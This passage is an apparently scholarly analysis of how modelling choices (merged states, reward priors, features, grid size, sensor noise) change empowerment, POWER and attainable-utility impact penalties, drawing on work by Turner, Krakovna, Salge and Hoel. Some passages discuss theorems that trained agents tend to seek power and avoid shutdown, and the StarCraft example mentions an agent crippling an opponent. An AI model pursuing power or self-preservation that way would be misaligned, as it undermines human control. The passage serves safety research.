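A variable that the agent can control adds a fixed amount. Suppose the agent carries a dial D with k positions, which it can set without giving up any other action and without affecting where it goes. Then

I(A, D; S, D) = H(S, D) − H(S | A) ≤ [H(S) − H(S | A)] + H(D) ≤ Emp + log₂ k,

where Emp is the empowerment without the dial. The agent reaches this bound by setting the dial independently of its other choices, with all k positions equally likely. A dial with 100 positions therefore adds 6.64 bits, which is more than the 5.9 bits that an agent on an open floor gets from five steps of walking.

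If the agent carries the dial everywhere, differences in empowerment between places remain. The start of the fork has 7.64 bits and L has 6.64, still 1 bit apart. Under POWER with uniform random goals over all the end states, the same dial increases the number of end states from 2 to 200 at the start and from 1 to 100 at L. The gap in POWER shrinks from 1/6 to about 0.005.

If the dial works only at L, whether the start or L ranks higher depends on the horizon. Over one step, the start has 1 bit and L has 6.64. Over two steps, the agent at the start can either go left and set the dial or go right, so the start has log₂ 101 ≈ 6.66 bits, slightly more than L.

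### Merging states inside the model

The data-processing inequality covers changes to the sensor readings that leave the world unchanged. Salge and colleagues (2014) separate the two explicitly, using one variable for the state of the world and another for the sensor reading. The world's state produces both the reading and the next state, so merging readings does not affect the world's transitions. Merging states of the world changes them, because the modeller has to construct transition probabilities for the merged state from those of its members. The result is a different channel, and the inequality does not apply to it.

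Suppose that in state a both actions lead to a dead end, and in state b one action leads to X and the other to Y. Empowerment is 0 bits at a and 1 bit at b. If a modeller merges a and b with equal weight, each action in the merged state leads to the dead end half the time and to its own destination half the time. This is an erasure channel, which either delivers a message intact or loses it. Its capacity is 1/2 bit, reached when the agent chooses each action with equal probability, so that H(S) is 1.5 bits and H(S | A) is 1 bit. Merging therefore raises the empowerment assigned to an agent in state a from 0 to 1/2 bit, although the agent has no influence there. POWER at a also rises, from 1/2 to 7/12.

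The modeller chooses the weights. If b has weight w, the merged state has w bits, so the modeller can give state a any score between 0 and 1. The true weights would be how often the agent is in each state, which depends on how the agent behaves.

For any fixed way of choosing actions, the mutual information of a mixture of channels is at most the average of their separate mutual informations. Salge and colleagues use this to show that an agent that cannot tell which state it is starting from has at most the average empowerment of those states. The merged score equals this average in the example of a and b. It is lower in the example of the swapped buttons, where the agent has 1 bit in both the normal and swapped states but 0 bits in the merged state.

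This limit applies only to the state where the agent starts. Suppose we add a corridor c whose only exit leads to a, and measure empowerment over two steps. In the true model, c and a have 0 bits and b has 1, for a total of 1 bit. When a and b are merged, the agent at c passes through a state where the merged model gives it some influence, so c, a and b each score 1/2, for a total of 1.5 bits.

Reachability has the same problem, because merging states can create a path that doesn't exist. For example, a river might separate the agent's home from a town, and a modeller might list both banks as one state, "at the river". In the model, walking inland from this state leads home half the time and to the town half the time. An agent that ends up at home can return to the river and try again, so with γᵣ = 1 the town's reachability is 1 even without a boat. With γᵣ = 0.9, the reachability r of the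 town from the river satisfies r = 0.45 + 0.405r, which gives r ≈ 0.76, although the true value without a boat is 0. Rowing across leaves the agent in the same state, so a boat is useless in this model. If the agent burned the only boat, the loss of the town would add nothing to its relative reachability penalty.

None of this happens if the states being merged behave alike, meaning that any given action leads from each of them to the same merged states with the same probabilities.

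### Less information, better decisions

Merging sensor readings can also never make the sensor more useful. A channel here turns a state of the world into a reading, and a decision maker sees the reading and picks a response. By Blackwell's theorem (1953), one channel is at least as good as another with the same inputs, for every goal and every distribution over inputs, exactly when we can produce the second by garbling the output of the first, meaning merging or scrambling its readings.

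Relabelling a channel's inputs leaves its capacity unchanged but can change the average payoff. Suppose an alarm line carries two equally frequent messages, "fire" and "leak". The right response is worth 2 for a fire and 1 for a leak. One message always arrives correctly, but the other is received as the first one time in ten. The average payoff is 1.40 if the fire message is the unreliable one and 1.45 if the leak message is, because errors on the fire message lose more value. The capacity is the same in both cases, because they differ only in how the inputs are labelled.

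The numbers come from *Coarse-graining and the Blackwell Order* (Rauh, Banerjee and colleagues, 2017). In *Shannon's comparison of channels characterized by optimal decision making*, Lämmel and Shikhman (2019) ask whether limiting the set of goals would make the two comparisons agree. They start from Claude Shannon's ordering, in which one channel includes another if we can produce the second by scrambling both the inputs and the outputs of the first. They prove that for some sizes of channel, including the smallest, with two inputs and two outputs, no set of goals ranks channels the way Shannon's ordering does. They recover an equivalence only by redefining usefulness.

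Rauh and colleagues also show that merging inputs, instead of swapping them, can raise the payoff. Their example can be recast as a medical test. Of eight patients, three are healthy, three have illness A and two have illness B. Each illness has its own drug. A doctor gives each patient one drug and scores a point whenever it matches the patient's illness. The test is positive for none of the healthy patients, two of the three with A, and both with B. The negatives are then three healthy patients and one with A, so the doctor gives them drug A and scores 1. The positives are two with A and two with B, so either drug scores 2, for a total of 3 out of 8.

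Now suppose the lab keeps the samples from healthy patients and patients with A in one rack, and for each of these patients tests a sample drawn at random from that rack. On average, a third of the healthy patients and a third of those with A test positive. The negatives then include two patients with A on average, so giving them all drug A scores 2. The positives still include two patients with B, so giving them all drug B scores 2. The total is 4 out of 8, although the mutual information between a patient's condition and the test result has fallen from 0.66 bits to 0.31. The original test was good at identifying healthy patients, which earns no points, and bad at separating A from B.

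Rauh and colleagues prove that this kind of merging never raises mutual information, whatever the distribution of inputs, so it cannot raise capacity. They add that the paradox matters only to someone who cannot use the merged variable directly. A doctor who knew which rack each sample came from would score 5 out of 8. But a model that merges states and predicts sensor readings from the merged state does what the lab does. We therefore cannot infer from a loss of information alone that an agent using the merged model will make worse decisions.

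### Effective information and fixed interventions

Empowerment can't rise when readings merge because it takes a maximum over all ways of choosing actions. *When the map is better than the territory* (Hoel, 2016) uses a related measure, effective information, which can rise when readings merge because it fixes the way of choosing in advance. Effective information is the mutual information between the state an experimenter imposes on a system and the system's next state, when the experimenter imposes every state equally often.

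One of Hoel's examples has four states. Each of the first three leads at random to any of those three, and the fourth always leads back to itself. Effective information is 0.81 bits. Merging the first three states into one leaves two states that each lead back to themselves, and effective information rises to 1 bit. Hoel calls such a gain causal emergence. He concludes that for some systems a coarse description captures cause and effect better than the most detailed one.

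The capacity of this system is 1 bit at both levels. An experimenter can already get 1 bit from the detailed description by imposing the fourth state half the time and each of the other three a sixth of the time. Imposing the two merged states equally often is equivalent, because Hoel defines an intervention on a merged state as an even mixture of interventions on its members. The gain therefore comes from a better distribution of interventions. In general, effective information after merging is the mutual information for one particular distribution over the detailed states, with the outcome read more coarsely, so it can never exceed the capacity of the detailed system. Hoel states this bound and relates causal emergence to error-correcting codes. He also notes that symmetric systems allow no gain, because the uniform distribution is already the best one.

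The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *Higher-level causation exists (but I wish it didn’t)*, objects that the whole effect is a matter of normalization. A uniform distribution over detailed states becomes non-uniform when they are merged into groups of different sizes. In the four-state example, the merged states get weights of 3/4 and 1/4, and the merged system then carries 0.81 bits, the same as the detailed one. Aaronson argues that a fair comparison has to keep the two distributions consistent, and the data-processing inequality then rules out any gain.

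*Causal Emergence* (2022), another critique of Hoel's paper, objects that interventions on his merged variables are ambiguous. For example, the effect of putting an agent in the merged state of a and b depends on whether the agent is really in a or in b, and the even mixture hides this. The critique also finds that the order of merging states and dropping variables can change the result.

In *Causal Emergence 2.0*, Hoel (2025) concedes that his earlier theory needed the uniform distribution to detect emergence. He still recommends the uniform distribution, because consistent distributions would force someone studying a light switch and a bulb to weight their states by the number of atoms in each. But he claims his new measures find gains even with consistent distributions. One of them adds determinism (how predictable the next state is) to specificity (how little the effects of different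 states overlap) and subtracts 1. It follows from his definitions that this equals the mutual information divided by log₂ n, where n is the number of states.

In the four-state example with consistent distributions, the mutual information is 0.81 bits before and after merging. The divisor falls from log₂ 4 = 2 to log₂ 2 = 1, so the score doubles from 0.41 to 0.81. This gain comes entirely from the shorter list of states. A theory of explanation may need a score that rises this way, since a shorter description that predicts equally well is a better one, but the system has no more influence on its future than before.

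*Partial Effective Information Decomposition for Synergistic Causality* (2026) still uses the uniform convention, imposing each merged state equally often and spreading the intervention evenly over its members. Weighting an agent's actions equally would avoid the search for the best distribution, but the fork with a duplicate "left" button would then score 0.918 bits, and listing the two left buttons as one action would raise the score to 1 bit without giving the agent any new ability.

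## Random goals over states or over features

POWER and the AUP penalty both average over goals, so a modeller must choose a probability distribution over goals before computing either. The IID reward prior draws each state's reward separately from a uniform distribution. It assumes that every listed state matters equally and that one state's reward tells us nothing about its neighbour's, so it is not a neutral way to represent ignorance of the goal. The choice of which states to list therefore also determines which goals are likely.

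### Uniform before the merge, not after

In the fork with the lamp, R1 (lit) and R2 (dark) have independent uniform rewards r₁ and r₂. A second modeller leaves out the lamp and gives R one uniform reward. The two modellers would agree about goals only if the reward of R equalled whatever the agent gets by going right in the first model.

If a draught controls the lamp, the agent's expected reward is the average (r₁ + r₂)/2, which has a triangular distribution that peaks at 1/2. A single uniform reward has a 10% chance of exceeding 0.9, but the average has only a 2% chance, because both draws have to be high. If the agent has a switch, it gets the larger of r₁ and r₂, which has a 19% chance of exceeding 0.9. So the two modellers assume different reward distributions, although both call them "IID uniform".

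Replacing the uniform distribution with another one doesn't help, because no IID prior that gives a finite POWER and lets goals differ keeps its form when states merge. Suppose the average of two independent draws from a distribution with a finite mean is distributed like one draw. Then so are the averages of four draws, eight draws and so on. By the law of large numbers these averages converge to the mean, so the distribution must put all its probability there, and every state gets the same reward under every goal. Now suppose instead that the larger of two draws is distributed like one draw. The chance that both draws lie below x is the square of the chance that one does, and only 0 and 1 equal their own squares, so the reward is again a constant. The Cauchy distribution, whose tails are so heavy that it has no mean, does keep its form under averaging, but the expected best of two Cauchy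 rewards is infinite.

### Carrying one prior across two descriptions

A modeller can avoid the inconsistency by choosing a prior for one description and calculating the other prior from it. The modeller starts with the detailed goal r, which gives each detailed state a reward, and replaces each reward with its expected value given only what the coarse description records about the goal. If the coarse description records r_L and the average m = (r₁ + r₂)/2, then by symmetry R1 and R2 each have an expected reward of m.

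Each policy's value is a weighted sum of the rewards, with weights that depend on how soon and how often the policy visits each state. The optimal value V∗ is the largest of these sums, and the largest of several weighted sums is a convex function of the rewards. Jensen's inequality, which puts a convex function of an average at or below the average of the function, then gives

V∗(s; E[r | coarse]) ≤ E[V∗(s; r) | coarse].

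Averaging both sides over all goals shows that this coarsening can lower the average optimal value but never raise it. The same holds for POWER, because the reward R(s) that it subtracts has the same average in both descriptions. The inequality applies only to coarsening the goals, with the transitions unchanged. If a modeller also merges the two banks of a river, the model can allow a crossing that doesn't exist.

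In the fork with a lamp switch, POWER is 3/4 when R1 and R2 have separate rewards and 31/48 when m replaces both. If a draught controls the lamp instead, POWER is 31/48 in both cases. So the fall from 2/3 to 31/48 after the chance split came from discarding R's uniform reward and drawing two new ones, not from the lamp itself.

Someone who trusts the original 2/3 can add the lamp without this jump. Keep r_R uniform, and let each goal put one of the two lamp states at r_R + δ and the other at r_R − δ. With a draught, POWER stays at 2/3 for every δ. With a switch it becomes

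2/3 + δ/2 + δ²/2 − δ³/6,

or about 0.677 for δ = 0.02. That seems a more reasonable reward for a light switch than the jump to 3/4. But δ measures how much people care about the lamp, and it doesn't appear anywhere in the list of states or the transitions.

### Goals built from features

People who write reward functions rarely assign a reward to each state separately. Pac-Man gets points for eating dots, and a robot hand is rewarded for solving a Rubik's cube. Most ways of permuting these rewards among states would give a high reward to one screen and a low reward to a nearly identical one, for no systematic reason. Alex Turner, who proved the permutation theorems with his co-authors, has raised this as a limitation of them.

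One alternative is to let the reward depend on features, meaning properties of a state such as the shape of the object the agent is standing on:

R(s) = α₁f₁(s) + … + α_d f_d(s).

The features f are fixed, and a random goal is a random set of weights α. (Another alternative would weight goals by how simply one can state them, but it needs a language to state them in.)

Turner's first example is a small gridworld. From the start, the agent can go left and end up on a blank square or a triangle, or go right and end up on a blank square, a circle or a star. If the five squares all have different rewards, the best square is on the right in 3/5 of the permutations of those rewards. The original theorem guarantees only that the best square is on the right at least as often as on the left, because the three squares on the right contain just one full copy of the set of two on the left.

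If the reward depends only on shape, blank squares are worth 0 under every goal, so they don't affect the agent's choice as long as some shape has a positive weight. There is one shape on the left and two on the right, so if the weights are all different, the agent goes right under 2/3 of their permutations. The average advantage of going right also doubles. With uniform rewards on squares, the expected best reward is 2/3 on the left and 3/4 on the right, a difference of 1/12. With uniform weights on shapes, it is 1/2 on the left and 2/3 on the right, a difference of 1/6.

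Other choices of features weaken or remove the majority. If the only features are "alive" and "dead", there are two weights to permute, and each outcome is optimal under one of the two permutations. With goals over raw states, the majority for staying alive might have been a thousand to one.

Turner also tries the agent's coordinates as features, so that R = α₁x + α₂y. In one grid, going up leads only to (0, 1), while going right gives access to (1, 0) among other squares. Swapping α₁ and α₂ turns any goal that favours up into one that favours right, so right is favoured at least half the time. In a second grid, going left leads to (−1, 0) and (−1, −1), and going right leads to (1, 0) and (1, 1). No swap of the weights maps one side onto the other, even though they look like mirror images. If both weights are −1, the agent goes left under every permutation, and if both are 1, it always goes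 right. The theorem doesn't determine which direction is favoured here, so a conclusion depends on which weights a designer would plausibly choose.

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* gives the general condition in its definitions. For the counting argument to work, every permutation that turns a goal favouring the smaller set of outcomes into one favouring the larger set must produce an admissible goal. Raw rewards over states always meet this condition, because every assignment of numbers to states is admissible. Whether realistic goals meet it is an empirical question, and they can fail to.

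Two of Turner's cases come from video games. In the strategy game *StarCraft II*, suppose the reward is a weighted sum of the resources an agent holds at the end. If some weight is positive, training produces agents that gather as much of that resource as they can, which requires surviving. If all the weights are negative, the agent learns to throw its resources away and is then indifferent to losing. If all are zero, it learns nothing. Turner accepts that the incentives in the negative case depend on details of the game. For example, an agent that starts with a huge stockpile might first have to cripple an opponent who can stop it from spending. In the *Minecraft* case, the reward has only two weights, for the iron ore and the coal in chests near the starting point after two in-game days. A positive weight on either gives a capable agent a reason to stay alive.

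These cases use more realistic goals but still treat the reward function as a description of what the trained agent pursues. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers* calls this loose language, because reward shapes a policy during training but doesn't guarantee that the trained policy will seek reward.

### Goals about air molecules

Victoria Krakovna, the first author of the relative reachability paper, made a related objection to AUP. In the real world, a state includes heat, convection currents and the position of every air molecule. She expects random goals over such states to mostly reward particular arrangements of molecules, so a penalty based on them would track things nobody cares about.

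An example like the fork shows how large this effect could be. Suppose an agent can break a vase at any time but can never mend it. If the states describe only the vase, breaking it lowers the best attainable reward by 1/6 on average, the same as going left at the fork. Now add 10,000 equally likely arrangements of the air, which the agent cannot influence, and draw a separate uniform reward for every combination of vase and air. What matters for each goal is then the average reward over the 10,000 states with an intact vase and the average over the 10,000 with a broken one. These averages typically differ by about 0.003, and breaking the vase lowers the best attainable reward by about 0.0016 on average. With M arrangements, the reduction is roughly 0.163/√M.

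Scaling the penalty by the agent's total ability doesn't fix this. The scaled penalty for breaking the vase falls from 0.25 to about 0.003, so λ would have to rise from 0.67 to about 50 to deter the agent as much as before. In the gridworlds of *Conservative Agency*, Turner and colleagues found that the agent never reaches the goal with any λ above 1. Reaching it ends the episode, which reduces every auxiliary value to zero and so incurs a scaled penalty of 1.

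Air that the agent can control distorts the penalty in a different way. If a fan lets the agent put the air in any of 100 arrangements, the agent can reach 200 combinations of vase and air. Breaking the vase leaves 100 of them and gives a penalty of about 0.005. Permanently disabling the fan leaves two and gives a penalty of about 0.33, some 67 times as large.

Krakovna's first suggestion was to limit what the agent can perceive. If it cannot sense air molecules, it cannot tell their arrangements apart, just as people cannot. But she noted that people also fail to perceive some things that matter to them, such as a poisonous gas. She also suggested choosing auxiliary goals that cover a broad sample of what people care about, or inferring preferences from the state of the world when the agent starts acting. For example, an intact vase in a busy room suggests that people have been avoiding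 it.

In a 2021 interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI risk research, she proposed making the states as coarse as possible while still capturing differences in the human reward function. If someone prefers green vases to red ones, the description must distinguish the two colors, but it can leave out the positions of the molecules inside the vase. She hoped that an agent trained on household tasks would form suitable features in the higher layers of its network, and that designers could define auxiliary goals over those features. She had not tried to build this.

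Krakovna's rule refers to human rewards, so it can't work without some knowledge of human values. She accepts this, and told AXRP that an impact measure probably cannot be both useful and neutral about values, a point she credits to Rohin Shah. One example, which she attributes to Stuart Armstrong, is an agent knocking a bucket of water into a swimming pool. This doesn't matter if the water is ordinary, but may matter a lot if it is some special kind. She does see one advantage over learning human values in full, since a separate impact penalty might be easier to inspect than one large learned reward function.

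Turner replied that the objection misreads AUP. In a gridworld, the auxiliary goals are about states only because the agent observes the state directly. In the version he proposed for the real world, the goals are about the agent's own actions and observations, and the calculation uses no model of what the world is made of. He expected even random goals to work there, because an action that greatly changes the agent's power changes how well it can pursue almost any goal.

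The arithmetic supports half of this reply. Random goals can register a large loss of power, since shutdown still incurs a scaled penalty of 1 however many arrangements of the air are on the list, but they do not reliably register a broken vase. Defining goals over observations has the same problem, because images also contain irrelevant detail, such as the flicker in each pixel of a million-pixel camera. If every possible image had an independent reward, that flicker would again hide the effect of breaking the vase.

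Speaking to AXRP the same year, Turner made a similar distinction. For a robot that shouldn't break things, he thought the auxiliary goals should have the same format as the main reward, which usually describes the world in terms of objects rather than molecules or temperature and pressure. For a very capable system, he expected the biggest losses to come from the system taking power, and he doubted that a penalty of this kind could cleanly prevent that.

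### Auxiliary goals in experiments

The original AUP experiments could not test the objection about irrelevant detail, because the five gridworlds that Turner and colleagues used had only a few dozen states each and almost no irrelevant detail. In one, taking the shortest path pushes a crate permanently into a corner. In others, a person paces across the route or a pallet moves towards someone waiting for it. By default, the agent had 30 random auxiliary goals. It explored at random for 4,000 practice episodes and mostly followed its current best policy for another 2,000.

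The version of AUP that planned with a perfect model of its world behaved well in all five. A standard learner without a penalty caused the side effect in three, and relative reachability failed two. Turner and colleagues attribute these failures to relative reachability's baseline and to the fact that it ignores gains in ability. They expected it to pass all five if it handled both as AUP does. This suggests that rewarding single states rather than all states at random made little difference at this scale.

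In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020), Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli moved to SafeLife, a much larger set of worlds based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die according to how many living neighbours they have. Carroll Wainwright and Peter Eckersley had introduced these worlds in *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), where they wrote that reachability and attainable-utility penalties needed more research before anyone could apply them to large, changing state spaces. SafeLife has billions of states, and learning a separate random reward for each would have taken an impractical amount of experience, so Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli had to use goals with more structure.

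The auxiliary goal came in two versions. The first used an autoencoder, a neural network trained to compress its input and reconstruct it. The agent took random actions for 100,000 steps, and the autoencoder learned to compress what the agent saw into a single number, which became the reward. The second used a random weighted sum of the pixels, with no learning. Both versions took a shrunken greyscale image of the game as input, so many different states already looked the same before either goal was applied.

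The agent then trained for about four million steps on the reward from its main task minus the penalty. The tasks were to build patterns of grey cells or remove red ones. The agent got no reward for leaving green cells alone, and the side-effect score measured how far the green cells ended up from where they would have been without the agent. The table compares AUP with the same learning algorithm trained without a penalty.

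| Task | Reward with learned feature | Side effects with learned feature | Side effects with random pixel sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building, few green cells | higher | 28% | slightly reduced |
| Building, more green cells | lower | 63% | slightly worse than learned feature |
| Building, random new cells appearing | 111% | 39% | 52% |
| Removing red cells | about equal | about 75% | no reduction |

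A cruder agent, which was penalized for every cell that differed from its starting value, did less damage than AUP in two of the tasks where nothing changed by itself, though it usually earned less reward. In the task where new yellow cells appeared at random, it usually earned no reward. Like the air, those cells change whatever the agent does, so a penalty that counts raw differences penalizes the agent for them.

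In SafeLife, one auxiliary goal worked well while four or eight did worse, although adding goals had reduced side effects in the gridworlds. Turner and colleagues also tried compressing the images into 4, 16 or 64 numbers and using random weighted sums of those numbers as goals. Side effects generally rose with the number of dimensions, probably because the agent learned to pursue the more complicated goals less well. Turner and colleagues suspect that one goal is enough because wrecking patterns lowers the best attainable value for many goals at once, but they leave open why larger sets of goals perform worse.

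The results are encouraging for AUP with structured goals, but they don't answer Krakovna's objection to random goals over states, because the experiment replaced those goals with smooth functions of a blurred image. The autoencoder also learns whichever feature best helps to reconstruct the images. Green cells are conspicuous on a SafeLife screen, but an autoencoder could miss a small, important detail such as a hairline crack in a photograph of a bridge.

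*Conservative Agency* suggests another way to choose auxiliary goals. A designer could first train the agent to handle vases, then to clean, then to make widgets, and keep what it learned about each task. When the agent later gets a more ambitious task, the penalty would apply to anything that affects its ability to do the earlier ones. The choice of training tasks would then determine the choice of features.

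*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) gives the designer still more choice by replacing the values of auxiliary goals with arbitrary scoring functions. It also replaces the hand-picked λ with one that the system adjusts as it runs, using conformal methods, which set a threshold from observed errors. This provides a provable limit on the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes, which the original AUP lacked. The limit covers only the outcomes that the designers have defined as undesirable.

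### Copies and units of features

Features solve the problem of the lamp. If no feature depends on the lamp, R1 and R2 have the same reward under every goal. POWER at the fork is then 2/3 whether the modeller lists one state or two, and whether a draught or a switch controls the lamp. Adding dust, air molecules or any other detail to the states doesn't change POWER or the AUP penalty, as long as the features don't depend on that detail and it doesn't affect where the agent can go. This also makes precise one reply to Thorstad's Dreamland, that a sophisticated agent would value its many similar states alike.

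But a modeller can split features as easily as states. Suppose the left side of Turner's gridworld has three triangles, one red, one green and one blue. If the features are shapes, the agent goes right under 2/3 of the permutations of distinct weights, as before. If the features are combinations of shape and colour, the left has three features and the right has two, so the agent goes right under 2/5 of the permutations. The modeller has to decide whether a red triangle and a green one count as different, which is the same kind of decision as whether to list the lamp.

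When features are numbers, the choice of units can change how many goals an action is best for. Suppose going right takes the agent one metre along x and going up takes it one metre along y, with independent uniform weights α₁ and α₂ on the two coordinates. Going right is then better for half of all goals. If the modeller records x in feet and leaves y in metres, going right scores 3.28α₁ and going up scores α₂, so going right is better for about 85% of goals. This change doesn't affect empowerment, but it can affect AUP. Turner and colleagues prove that multiplying every auxiliary reward by the same positive number multiplies the penalty by that number, which cancels when the scaling factor is itself a penalty. Switching one coordinate to feet multiplies only part of each reward, so there is no common factor to cancel.

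## Continuous states and the size of the grid

Positions, angles and speeds vary continuously, so a modeller who wants to count states has to divide each quantity into cells. The cells can be as small as the computer's memory allows. Reachable-state counts, empowerment and POWER all depend on the cell width, and some of these scores do not converge as the cells shrink.

### Counting cells

Suppose the left-hand road of the fork leads to a beach 200 metres long, where the agent can walk to any point, and the right-hand road leads to a lawn 10 metres square, where it can also stand anywhere. A grid with cells of width ε puts about V/ε^d cells on a region with d dimensions and volume V (a length if d is 1, an area if d is 2). The logarithm of the count is

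log n = log V − d · log ε,

which grows without limit as ε shrinks. Each halving of the cell width adds d bits, so it adds 1 bit on the beach and 2 on the lawn.

| Cell width | Beach, 100 m | Beach, 200 m | Lawn, 10 m × 10 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m | 6.64 bits | 7.64 bits | 6.64 bits |
| 50 cm | 7.64 | 8.64 | 8.64 |
| 10 cm | 9.97 | 10.97 | 13.29 |
| 1 cm | 13.29 | 14.29 | 19.93 |

The two beaches differ by 1 bit on every grid, because the ε terms cancel when two regions have the same dimension, leaving log(V₁/V₂). The lawn scores lower than the longer beach on grids coarser than 50 cm, the same at 50 cm, and higher on every finer grid. A lawn of any size scores higher than a beach of any length if the grid is fine enough.

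The lawn has its advantage only if the modeller records just the position along the beach. If the beach is 5 metres wide and the modeller records the width too, the beach covers 1,000 square metres and has ten times as many cells as the lawn. So the modeller chooses the number of dimensions as well as the cell width.

The placement of the cell boundaries can also affect measured empowerment. Salge and colleagues describe an agent that moves 0.2 per step along a line, and a modeller who rounds its position to the nearest whole number. From 1.5 the agent can reach 1.3 or 1.7, which round to 1 and 2. From 1.0 it can reach 0.8 or 1.2, which both round to 1. The agent appears to have 1 bit of empowerment at 1.5 and none at 1.0, although the line is the same everywhere. If the agent's own sensor rounded in this way, its empowerment really would differ between the two positions.

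Relative reachability averages over the listed states, so it doesn't grow with the length of the list. With γᵣ = 1 and an agent that can reach every cell, it tends towards the fraction of the cells that an action cuts off. This fraction still depends on the cell size. Closing the road to the 200-metre beach cuts off two-thirds of the cells when they are 1 metre wide and 2% when they are 1 centimetre wide, because the lawn's cells then far outnumber the beach's.

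Imprecise movement causes another problem. Suppose each of the agent's steps lands at a random point in the 10-centimetre stretch of beach around its target, and the agent can keep trying. With γᵣ = 0.9, the reachability of a given cell is 0.47 if the cells are 1 centimetre wide and 0.08 if they are 1 millimetre wide. This reachability tends to 0 as the cells shrink, and so does the penalty for losing any part of the beach.

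### Volume depends on coordinates

Unlike the counts, which diverge, the difference log(V₁/V₂) converges as the grid gets finer. But its limit can change if the modeller measures the same regions in other coordinates, which limits its use as a replacement for the counts.

Suppose two carts each have a mass of 2 kilograms, so that a cart's kinetic energy in joules is the square of its speed in metres per second. The first cart's motor can bring it to any energy from 0 to 1, and the second cart's motor can bring it to any energy from 1 to 3. These ranges have lengths 1 and 2, so on a fine grid of energies the second cart has 1 bit more empowerment. The corresponding speeds range from 0 to 1 and from 1 to 1.73, with lengths 1 and 0.73, so on a fine grid of speeds the second cart has 0.45 bits less. Both grids use equal cells, and refining them further doesn't settle which cart has more options.

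When x becomes y = g(x), the volume of a region becomes the integral of |det g′(x)| over the region, where g′ is the matrix of derivatives. If g only changes units, shifts the origin or rotates the axes, this factor is constant and cancels from the difference in log volume between two regions of the same dimension. If the factor varies from place to place, as it does when speed is converted to energy, it can change which region is larger.

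Even a change of units affects comparisons across dimensions. The beach is 200 metres long and the lawn covers 100 square metres, so the beach has the larger number. Switching to feet reverses the order, since the beach is 656 feet long and the lawn covers 1,076 square feet.

### Random goals on a fine grid

Under an IID uniform prior, an agent that can stop in any of n cells has an expected best reward of n/(n+1). With cells 1 metre wide, this is 0.67 for a 2-metre stretch of beach and 0.995 for the whole 200-metre beach. With cells 1 centimetre wide, it is 0.995 for the short stretch and 0.99995 for the whole beach. As the grid gets finer, POWER approaches 1 for any region that the agent controls exactly, whatever its size.

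If an agent's steps scatter over 10 centimetres, POWER instead approaches 1/2 for every region as the cells shrink. The value of aiming at a spot is the average reward of the cells where the agent might land. With cells 1 millimetre wide, this is an average of 100 independent draws, which has a mean of 1/2 and a standard deviation of 0.029. Finer cells bring it still closer to 1/2. In the limit, POWER depends only on whether the agent's control is perfect.

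Both limits arise because the IID prior gives neighbouring cells unrelated rewards, so a typical goal assigns a high reward to one spot and none to another a millimetre away. The prior also changes form when cells merge, so modellers who use different grids assume different distributions over goals.

One remedy is to draw a random reward that varies smoothly over space. A simple version puts a post every ℓ metres along the beach, draws an independent uniform reward for each post, and interpolates linearly between neighbouring posts. The highest reward is then always at a post, because a straight line reaches its maximum at one of its ends. With m posts, the expected best reward is m/(m+1), and adding grid points between the posts doesn't change it.

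The length scale ℓ now affects the scores as the cell width did before. If ℓ is 1 metre, a 2-metre stretch starting at a post has three posts and scores 0.75, and the whole beach scores 0.995. If ℓ is 1 centimetre, the scores are 0.995 and 0.99995. If ℓ is 50 metres, they are 0.507 and 0.83.

This is still an improvement, because ℓ has a meaning that the cell width lacked. It is the distance over which a goal's reward can change substantially. That distance may be several metres for someone looking for a place to put a towel, and less than a millimetre for someone threading a needle. But a map of the beach doesn't determine ℓ, so the modeller has to choose it. The modeller also has to choose the coordinates, which matters because, for the carts, a fixed length scale in energy is not a fixed length scale in speed.

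### Why empowerment needs noise

Empowerment doesn't use a distribution over goals, but it can be infinite for continuous quantities. If an agent can stop at any exact point on a beach and read its position exactly, it can encode an unlimited amount of information in the decimal places.

For continuous states, the formula uses differential entropy, h(S) = −∫ p(s) log p(s) ds, where p is a probability density. For a uniform distribution over a region of volume V, it equals log V, which is negative if V is less than 1. Salge and colleagues consider a channel in which the reading S is an exact copy of the action A. Given the action, the density of S is concentrated on a single point, so h(S | A) is minus infinity and the mutual information h(S) − h(S | A) is infinite.

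A simulation has a finite number of action sequences, so its empowerment values are finite. But if every sequence ends at a slightly different point, every state gets the maximum score, and empowerment can't distinguish good positions from bad ones. Researchers therefore assume that readings are noisy or have limited resolution.

With noise, empowerment keeps its invariance under changes of coordinates. If a smooth one-to-one function g turns each reading S into g(S), then

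h(g(S)) = h(S) + E[log |g′(S)|].

The conditional entropy h(g(S) | A) exceeds h(S | A) by the same average, so the extra term cancels in the difference. This is the continuous version of the proof that renaming readings leaves empowerment unchanged. Differential entropy alone lacks this property because nothing cancels the extra term.

We can also work out how noise takes over the role of the grid. Suppose the agent can aim for any reading in a region of the line, and the actual reading has a small Gaussian error with standard deviation σ(s), which may vary from place to place. Gaussian noise has entropy log(σ√(2πe)), so if the agent aims according to a density p,

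I ≈ −∫ p(s) log[p(s) σ(s)] ds − log √(2πe).

The first term is largest when p is proportional to 1/σ, so that the agent aims more often where the readings are precise. The capacity is then

C ≈ log₂ ∫ ds/σ(s) − 2.05 bits.

If σ is constant and the region has length V, this equals log₂(V/(4.13σ)), so the noise has the same effect as a grid with cells 4.13σ wide. As σ shrinks, the capacity grows without limit, just as the cell count does when the grid is made finer.

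These cells change with the coordinates, unlike those of an ordinary grid. If a speed gauge replaces an energy gauge and has the same physical error, converted into units of speed, ds and σ(s) both change by the factor |g′|, so the integral stays the same. With an error of 0.01 joules at every energy, the carts have about 4.6 and 5.6 bits in either unit. If the modeller instead assumes an error of 0.01 metres per second at every speed, they have about 4.6 and 4.1 bits.

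Equal noise at every energy and equal noise at every speed are different claims about the gauges, and an engineer could test them with real instruments. A simulation may have no gauge to test, so the cart that scores higher depends on which one the modeler assumes.

The same issue affects changes of units. Suppose a reading is g times the action plus Gaussian noise of variance N, and the agent's actions can have a variance of at most P, called the power limit. Without such a limit the agent could space its actions so far apart that the noise wouldn't matter. The capacity is

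C = ½ log₂(1 + g²P/N).

If a modeller records the reading in units a tenth of the size, g becomes ten times larger. If N stays the same, the capacity rises by ½ log₂ 100, or about 3.3 bits, when the signal is much stronger than the noise. The increase is 2.8 bits if g²P/N was 1 before the change, and 0.5 bits if it was 0.01. If the modeller also converts the noise to the new units, N becomes 100 times larger and the capacity doesn't change.

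### Monte Carlo estimates

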